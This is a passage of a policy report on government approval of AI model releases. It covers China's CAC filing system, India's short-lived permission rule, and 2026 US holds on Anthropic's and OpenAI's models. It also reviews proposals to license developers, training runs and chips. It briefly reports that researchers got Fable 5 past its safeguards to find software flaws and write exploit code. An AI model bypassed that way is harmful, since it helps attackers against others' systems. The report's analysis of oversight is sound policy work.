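| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering full review only for riskier models. The agency completed about 20 full filings a month that year, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. It publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the queue has gone.

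Reported waits range from two to six months. In 2024 an employee of a Hangzhou AI company said that testing took months of trial and error, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut the average there from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions still estimates three to six months for a full filing and two to three for the simpler route. The consultancy may count preparation time that the officials leave out, and each has a reason to prefer its own figure. If Beijing's two-month average held nationwide, about 100 services would be under review at any time.

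### Enforcement through app stores and campaigns

On July 31, 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps from its Chinese app store. It told the developers that they lacked the permits required under earlier rules on synthetic media, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023). The government can also order technical measures, such as blocking, against foreign services that break the rules.

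Many domestic services seem to have launched without permission. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against misuse of AI and made missing filings one of its first targets. Zhu and Lü report that the first stage dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products. That is over six times the number of products on both official lists in October. The figure suggests that small developers often launch first and wait for officials to notice, but it does not show how many skipped the procedure, because some of the 14,000 had broken other rules, such as those on illegal content.

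### What the procedure slowed

The launch dates of well-known Chinese models show a long delay in 2023 and none for a leading model in 2025.

| Model | First shown or released | Open to the Chinese public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE Bot (Baidu) | March 16, 2023, by invitation | August 31, 2023 | 168 days |
| Tongyi Qianwen (Alibaba) | April 11, 2023, by invitation | September 13, 2023 | 155 days |
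| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 20, 2025, as open weights | January 20, 2025 | None |

The 2023 gaps probably overstate the effect of review. The government published draft rules only in April of that year, and Baidu opened ERNIE Bot 16 days after the final rules took effect, so both companies spent much of the time waiting for the government to set up a procedure. They were also improving their chatbots with invited users.

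DeepSeek had filed its chatbot in 2024, so it could offer R1 through a service that officials had already reviewed. It is unlikely to have held back a finished R1 for long while waiting for permission, as a company could in principle do in secret, because it built R1 on its V3 model, which it had released only 25 days before R1.

The longest recorded delay affected a foreign product. Apple launched its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024 but did not complete a Chinese filing for them until July 2026, according to Sina's *上线在即？* (2026). Apple then needed another filing to cover tablets and laptops, which it completed in November, according to Jiemian News's *Apple智能”生成式人工智能服务新增苹果平板、笔记本电脑两类场景，已完成备案* (2026). Safety testing is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 months. Apple had to find a Chinese partner, and the Financial Times reported in 2025 that the application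 had stalled because of the trade dispute with the United States. An approval rule lets officials delay a product for reasons unrelated to its safety, much as European governments did with genetically modified crops.

Publishing a model's weights seems to bypass the procedure. The Interim Measures regulate services to the public and do not mention publishing weights. Alibaba posted the weights of Qwen-7B, a small model related to its chatbot Tongyi Qianwen, on August 3, 2023, almost six weeks before it opened the chatbot to everyone. A company in China that builds a public service on such a model still has to file, but private and foreign users do not.

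The filing system has probably done little to slow frontier research, since it doesn't cover training or internal use. It does add work, because staff have to filter data and retrain models to pass the tests. Bit Wise suggests that companies might turn toward business customers or launch abroad first to avoid the wait.

Chinese models have still trailed the American frontier by several months, but a shortage of advanced chips is a more likely cause than the filing system. The shortage delays the completion of a model, while filing delays only its public launch. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on chips from China's Huawei.

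Use of generative AI in China has grown quickly despite the rules. According to official figures, 515 million people there were using it in June 2025, about twice as many as six months earlier. Use might have grown even faster without the filing system, but any lost growth must be small compared with the growth that occurred.

### Political content and catastrophic risk

The national standard mainly concerns what a model says. Of its 31 risks, eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting people to overthrow the state and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, seven are harms to other people's rights, and two are inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields. None specifically covers help with biological weapons, the ability to break into computers, or a model that escapes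 its developer's control. The official tests have a similar emphasis, and The Decoder reports that many of the questions concern politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* concludes that the government's first priority is to keep control of information, and that companies have lighter pre-release duties for other risks.

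The speed of Chinese review is therefore weak evidence about how long a review for catastrophic risk would take. Chinese officials know which answers they want to prevent and can count them. They can also tolerate mistakes, since a model may give up to 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. That pass mark would be useless if a single failure could cause a disaster. The procedure would also miss dangers from theft of a model, its internal use by the developer, and publication of its weights.

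### India's two-week permission rule

India tried to require permission with far less preparation than China. On March 1, 2024, its information technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Days earlier, Google's Gemini had angered the government with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The advisory set no tests and did not explain how officials would decide. Startup founders and investors objected, and a minister soon said the advisory applied only to large platforms. On March 15, the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked for warning labels on unreliable models.

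The advisory did not last long enough to have any measurable effect on releases. China's rule lasted partly because the CAC already supervised internet companies and had been collecting algorithm filings for more than a year.

### China's plans for an AI law

China still had no general AI law in November 2026. The government had planned to send a draft to the legislature as early as 2023, but it kept issuing narrower rules instead. A rule on AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, and the CAC's latest notice lists one such service among the new filings. The national planning agency promised in July to speed up work on an AI law, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). It repeated the promise on November 3 and said the country would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety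 valve'* (2026). Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the Interim Measures exempt, but they would not necessarily require developers to get permission.

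## Government holds on AI releases in the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced two AI models off the market and restricted the launch of a third, about two months before it finished designing its review procedure. Chinese companies, by contrast, know what they have to file and which office to send it to.

### The order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and to select those partners together with officials. This part of the order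 explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review. Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March, dropped his opposition once the review was shortened to 30 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks also kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory.

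Just Security's legal essay *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30-day limit applies to release to trusted partners, not to the public. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long a model may stay with this group, so a developer could comply fully and still keep a model from the public for months.

The order invokes no statute, and the essay predicts that courts would quickly block a compulsory version without one. On the day of the signing, the law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers "retain control over the timing of public release". That was a fair reading of the order, but the Commerce Department used other powers ten days later.

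### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They were two forms of one model, as were their 5.1 successors. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

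The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, attackers could still get the same results from other models while Fable 5 was suspended. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also reports that CAISI, the government's testing center, considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

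The government may have had reasons other than the Amazon report. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites Axios reporting that officials had already asked Anthropic to pause the release and failed to persuade it. One official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. That is a more coherent case for a hold than the Amazon report, because it gives the delay a purpose and an end point. However, the letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

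The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised to watch for security problems, tell the government about malicious users and contribute to standards for later models, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

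#### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department's letter relied on export law, which lets officials privately tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, casts doubt on whether that law covers the letter's restrictions. One rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter barred all foreign nationals and identified no such use.

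The larger problem is that a user of Fable 5 may not receive anything that counts as an export. If an American company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. This rule applies only if the company "releases" the technology, and Fable 5's users send questions and get answers without seeing the weights or the code. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

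The department could reply that access gives away part of the technology, because foreign companies can distill a model by collecting enough of its answers. The essay counters that a programmer can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the program as this kind of export. The comparison seems legally sound, although distillation is probably a greater practical threat to an AI company than reconstruction is to most software firms.

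Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. That theory could justify blocking some answers, but the letter restricted the models as a whole. The department would have a stronger case for restricting access to the weights, since the essay accepts that giving them to a foreign employee is probably a release.

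The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the case may be moot. Anthropic disagreed with the letter but obeyed it immediately, so a legally doubtful order made a leading model unavailable worldwide within hours. A developer with less to lose or a better chance in court might not comply so readily.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

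On June 24, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of partners first. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had made the request. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

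OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman wrote that day that the company had been planning a launch open to everyone. The government consented on July 8, and OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, so the hold lasted 13 days.

OpenAI cooperated but objected to the procedure. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and people who defend computer systems. Altman was more positive after the hold, calling the government's technical abilities "impressive" and saying OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He did not list the changes, so outsiders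 cannot judge whether they made the model safer or whether OpenAI would have made them anyway.

### Unpublished rules and a voluntary accord

By mid-July the government was also deciding which organizations could have early access to new models, two people told CNBC. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these partners themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies needed government approval for their partner lists, while the White House called participation voluntary.

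At a meeting on August 4, officials presented the voluntary framework required by the June order to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies agreed to it. The government decided not to publish the framework, so the public does not know which models it covers or what thresholds it uses (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reports that smaller AI developers were unhappy. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it would prevent American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect pre-release testing by the British AI Security Institute.

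At the end of September, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would largely police itself. On October 4 he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump assigned it to coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, consumers and religious groups, a role quite different from a drug regulator's. Neither the accord nor the task force has led to any publicly known hold.

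### The known holds

Up to the start of December 2026, the government had publicly held three models. Anthropic then announced a longer delay of its own.

| Model | Kind of hold | Length | What the hold restricted | What changed before wider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Government, after launch | 19 days (June 12 to July 1) | Use by foreign nationals; Anthropic shut it off for everyone | New classifier; promises to the government |
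| Claude Mythos 5 | Government, after a launch to selected partners | 14 days for some US organizations (June 12 to 26), longer for others | As for Fable 5 | Government approved the first organizations to regain access |
| GPT-5.6 | Government, before general release | 13 days (June 26 to July 9) | Everyone except about 20 approved companies at first | "Many changes", which OpenAI has not listed |
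| New Anthropic model, not yet released | Company's own decision, before release | Six weeks planned, announced November 30 | Public release and much of the staff's use | Stronger safeguards against misuse, still in development |

Only the hold on GPT-5.6 resembles pre-market approval, because a finished product waited for official consent before its general release, though about 20 companies could use it during the hold. The action against Fable 5 was a recall, which is closer to the FDA's power to take a drug off the market.

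The table may be incomplete. A developer could give officials a model 30 days before its planned launch, and if nobody mentioned the review, the launch would look like any other.

### What the holds delayed

#### Public access and customers

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days later than planned, and the public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, though people could still use each company's earlier models. Some outsiders had access to GPT-5.6 well before its general release. On the day of that release, the head of one software company said he had been testing it "for months".

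The Fable 5 suspension was harder on business customers than the GPT-5.6 hold, because some had three days to start relying on the model and then lost it without warning. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer than 19 days to get it back, since Anthropic restored its own services first. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. These checks would be expensive for a global chatbot and could deter some companies from adopting the newest models.

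The new classifier may have burdened users more than the 19-day suspension did. When it blocks a programmer's harmless request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and this could continue long after the suspension ended. Anthropic said it would refine the classifier to block fewer harmless requests.

#### Rival releases

The holds did not stop competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from releasing updated models in the same week as the general release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI may have gained some customers while Fable 5 was unavailable, but for the last few days of June officials were holding back the best models of both OpenAI and Fable 5's developer. Neither company has published figures showing how many customers switched.

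#### Internal work

The letter to Anthropic was the only one of the government's holds that could have slowed research directly, because it barred the company's foreign employees from using both models. The preview restrictions on GPT-5.6 did not apply to OpenAI's own use of the model. Under the export rules, citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals, so most of Anthropic's staff could presumably continue, but employees on temporary visas could not. Anthropic has not said how many people lost access or how much work they missed. By August it was already relying on the stronger, unreleased Model 2, so any damage to its internal work was probably short-lived.

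#### The next model

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That was 84 days after the launch of Fable 5, which had been off the market for 19 of those days, nearly a quarter of its time as the current version. Anthropic permanently lost those 19 days of sales unless the suspension also delayed Fable 5.1.

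These dates do not suggest a slowdown. They are consistent with a delay of about two weeks that did not grow, as expected when developers can keep working during a hold. But one interval between models is very little evidence, and Anthropic's launches were irregular before the government intervened.

#### What a comparison would have to show

Measuring the holds' effect properly would require a similar developer that the government left alone. The government restricted both leading companies in the same month, so neither can serve as a comparison for the other. Meta and SpaceXAI are not close comparisons either, because they were trying to catch up and their release dates depended on different work.

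Several important effects of the holds remain unknown. The holds may have prevented cyberattacks by giving defenders time to repair their systems, but nobody has published a count of the flaws defenders fixed because of the extra weeks. Developers may now finish models earlier to leave time for review, or they may let officials test unfinished versions and lose no time. The dates on which developers complete their models and hand them to the government would help to settle this, but outsiders cannot collect them because the scheme is secret and voluntary.

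### Voluntary review or arbitrary licensing

A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Sacks wrote during the suspension that the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release as soon as possible, provided Anthropic fixed the safety problem. The administration lifted the controls in under three weeks, which supports his account. The official's claim is harder to reconcile with the GPT-5.6 launch, because OpenAI waited for the government's consent and released the model the day after getting it.

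Critics on the right and left say the system amounts to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology policy group, complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get permission. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that Anthropic's treatment was an implicit threat to every other developer. The threat may well have worked, since OpenAI agreed to its preview less than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, though OpenAI presented its cooperation as the quickest way to a general release.

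The critics also worry about political favoritism. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Defense Department since February, when the department labeled it a "supply chain risk" because it would not drop contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center reports that a federal judge found this label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute influenced the suspension, and the later hold on OpenAI's model supports their denial somewhat. But when the rules are secret, a developer cannot show that officials have treated it differently from a rival. Just Security adds that large companies may like this arrangement, since they helped design the framework and smaller competitors may struggle to become trusted partners.

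Anthropic's complaint was narrower. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent and fair process. It also warned that recalling every model with a minor flaw in its safeguards would essentially halt all new releases. New models were still released in July and September, but they might not have been if officials had kept to the standard they seemed to apply in June.

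Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards must be before the government should act. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass technique on four points: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first point, because other models gave the same help. An agreed scale could make future recalls more predictable, but companies should not write it or assign the scores alone.

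The Brennan Center doubts that 30 days is long enough for officials to test a model, settle disagreements with its developer and see the problems fixed, especially since the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency has lost a third of its staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary review will miss models whose developers decline to take part.

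Anthropic's decision to delay its own model gives some support to the view that a hold of a few weeks does a developer little harm. On November 30 its head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its latest model by six weeks to improve its safeguards, and perhaps longer if they were not good enough by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company also limited its own employees' use of the model, which none of the government's holds did for the whole staff, and said it would experiment with waiting two weeks before using new models to train later ones. Amodei called such delays "costly", but Anthropic accepted a wait more than three times as long as the one the government imposed on GPT-5.6, despite being in a close race with OpenAI and Google. However, Anthropic chose this delay, knew what the time was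 for and could end it when the work was done, whereas in June it had no idea how long the government would keep its models off the market.

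## Proposals to require approval for training, chips or developers

Approval before release comes late for AI, because by then the company has finished training the model and may have been using it for weeks. Several proposals would require permission earlier, for things officials can find and stop more easily than a file of model weights. Licensing would apply to identifiable companies, permits for large training runs would let the regulator act before there are weights to copy, and chip controls would cover physical objects it can inspect.

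### Licensing the developer

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), by researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, set out much of the early case for these proposals. It describes three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably stop a released model from causing harm, and models spread quickly to people who did not build them. The researchers wanted safety standards, registration so that governments would know who was building what, and some means of enforcement. One option they discussed was requiring a license to release a frontier model, and perhaps another to develop one. They warned that licensing could entrench the leading companies.

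A developer's license would work rather like a bank's charter. The company would have to show that it can secure its weights, test its models and handle accidents, and inspectors would check periodically. A licensed company could release new models without waiting, unless the law also required approval for each one. The rule would therefore slow AI mainly by keeping out new companies. It would also share the weakness the FDA found in its Pre-Cert pilot, since a well-run company can still build a dangerous product.

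Congress has come closer to registering developers than to licensing them. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, included a public registry of large developers and required them to disclose their owners (*Congress moves at tech pace*). An earlier draft of the bill, the Great American AI Act, counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). A revenue test exempts universities and small firms, but it would also exempt a company that had raised billions from investors and not yet sold anything.

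### Permission before a large training run

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes a scheme with two main approval points that covers only the largest AI projects. The developer needs permission to start a large training run and, after testing the finished model, permission to deploy it. Monitoring continues after release.

Requiring approval before training protects against theft and internal use better than a hold on release does, because it applies before there is a model to steal or use. But officials would have to decide before anyone could test the model. Developers can predict fairly well how far additional training will reduce a model's average prediction error, but they are much less able to predict which skills it will gain. Officials would therefore rely mostly on evidence about the company's security, its testing plans and the abilities of its previous model.

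Large training runs are hard to hide. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law, would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days and draw roughly 45 megawatts. The chip seller, the electricity company and probably nearby residents would therefore know about the data center, but not what the developer was using it for.

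A developer could avoid losing time by applying for approval of its next training run while still working on the last one. If officials insisted on seeing the last model's test results first, every round would include a wait, which would slow the pace of development rather than delay it once.

### Control of chips and cloud services

According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), computing power is easier to regulate than data or software because governments can detect large clusters of chips, deny access to them and count them, and because a handful of companies dominate the supply chain. A buyer also cannot copy a chip.

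The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent the same chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the license is for the chips, the government may not have to argue that using a computer remotely is an export, an argument that was the weak point of its June letter to Anthropic.

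This rule slows development by leaving a company short of computing power, and no official tests an AI model under it. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses its overseas chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Halving the pace of releases would be a slowdown, but this is a forecast, and Moonshot might find other chips.

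A government could use the same method at home. Cloud companies would have to see a customer's training permit before renting them more than a set amount of computing power. Developers with their own data centers would need a permit to buy the chips.

Smuggling is the obvious weakness of requiring approval for chips. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of the company's chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. Even so, a smuggler has to move thousands of heavy, expensive machines to supply one large training run.

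### The proposals in Congress

Earlier bills used compute thresholds to decide which models needed review. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers above such a threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A 2024 Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

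Congress had three more ambitious proposals by December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The table also includes a draft that Anthropic had been circulating privately.

| Proposal | When the government could stop a model | Who would test it | Likely effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
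| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Before any release, because each model needs approval | Independent organizations | Delay; a slowdown if a queue forms |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | When it judges a release unacceptably dangerous; tests begin before internal use | Government staff inside the companies | Delay, and a slowdown if officials limit the growth of capabilities |
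| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | When it finds a model dangerous | Independent organizations | Little, unless officials block models often |
| Anthropic's draft | When a judge accepts that a catastrophe is imminent | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Very little |

The MONITOR Act is the proposal most like drug approval. Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

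The FRONTIER Act would require less. Its July version set duties based on the developer's size, including risk plans, outside audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision still has no binding federal safety standards. The bill's duties would overlap with work the largest companies already do, so they would probably delay those companies very little.

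In September, opponents blocked a narrower bill that would have given the government 45 days of access to new models. If the 45 days began only when a model was finished, and the developer had to wait for them to end, every release would come 45 days late. If capability doubled every 120 days, the public would then have about 77% of the frontier's capability. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another draft from that month, which would have given AI companies a legal duty of care but overridden state laws.

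#### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. A judge in Washington, D.C., would then have to agree before the government could block the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

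Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The suspension of Fable 5 supports this. Officials acted on a bypass that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Under the draft, they would have struggled to convince a judge that 50 deaths were imminent. Anthropic may want that outcome, since it considered the suspension unjustified, but a model can be dangerous for months before any particular disaster is imminent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft after safety advocates objected.

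#### Limits on the growth of capabilities

The SAFE AI Act could slow AI development by design. It would let CAISI impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what companies put into development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research.

Suppose frontier capability would otherwise double every 120 days, but officials allow only one doubling every 180 days. After 360 days, developers would have reached four times the starting level instead of eight, and the difference would keep growing. To enforce this limit, officials would need to measure capability reliably. METR could not get a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a company and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a model was twice as capable as its predecessor.

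Limits on inputs, such as computing power, would be easier to check. They would slow progress without stopping it, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

The sponsors are still revising the bill, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that the bill is built to adapt as the technology changes. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If capability doubled every 120 days, it would double four or five times before those measures took effect.

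### How falling training costs erode a compute threshold

Developers need less computation each year to train a model to the same level of ability, which makes any fixed compute threshold less effective over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

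The computing power for Llama 3.1 405B cost roughly $170 million. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so reaching a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $450 million at the same price per operation. The table shows how cheaply a developer could later build an equally capable model if chips did not improve.

| Years after the rule starts | Operations needed | Cost of computing power | H100 chips needed for a 90-day run |
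|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $450 million | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | $160 million | 11,000 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | $56 million | 4,000 |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | $20 million | 1,400 |

Developers could build this model without permission after the first day. After three years, building it would cost about $3 million at one end of the interval and $75 million at the other. Better chips would lower the cost further, and AI's growing role in research may also have sped up the gains since 2023.

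A fixed threshold would catch more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, because companies keep increasing the size of their largest training runs. Officials could raise the threshold to keep covering only the leaders, which works if the rule is meant to slow the frontier. But to keep a dangerous ability scarce, they would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same level of danger, and a single threshold can't do both. Lowering it brings in more applicants each year until there are too many to review, so such a rule can give people a few years to build defenses but can't keep the ability scarce indefinitely.

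Congress could add other triggers, such as a company's total spending on AI research or a model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Test scores would measure danger most directly, but they are available only after training, so regulators could not use them to decide who needs a permit to train.

#### Computation after training

A developer can also make a model perform better by letting it work longer on each problem, and a training threshold doesn't count the extra computation. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, reported in December 2024 that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on one set of puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation per puzzle.

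This computation still has to run on chips. A model with 400 billion weights needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to produce each token. Running 100,000 copies at 50 tokens a second would take at least 10,000 of the chips in the earlier example, enough for a cloud company to notice. Cloud controls could limit the use of AI agents in large numbers, including for AI research, but they would do little about a criminal who needs only one copy, which can run on one or two servers.

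### Enough examiners

The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a testing requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with releases. The Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Congresswoman Trahan's office. If five companies each released five leading models a year, CAISI could spend an average of at most $4 million on each review with that budget. That is little compared with the cost of training a model, so Congress could easily recover it through fees, as it did with drug companies. Hiring would be harder, because qualified reviewers can earn far more at the companies they would be examining.

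The regulator also needs authority. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official in charge without the Senate confirmation that other under secretaries need. This would fill the post quickly but might leave the official poorly placed to refuse a powerful company.

Private testers could add capacity, and the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator could still go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat in which pollution auditors were assigned to factories at random, paid from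 a common fund and had some of their readings rechecked. The auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. An AI regulator could use the same arrangements for evaluators. However, the Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with about five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch.

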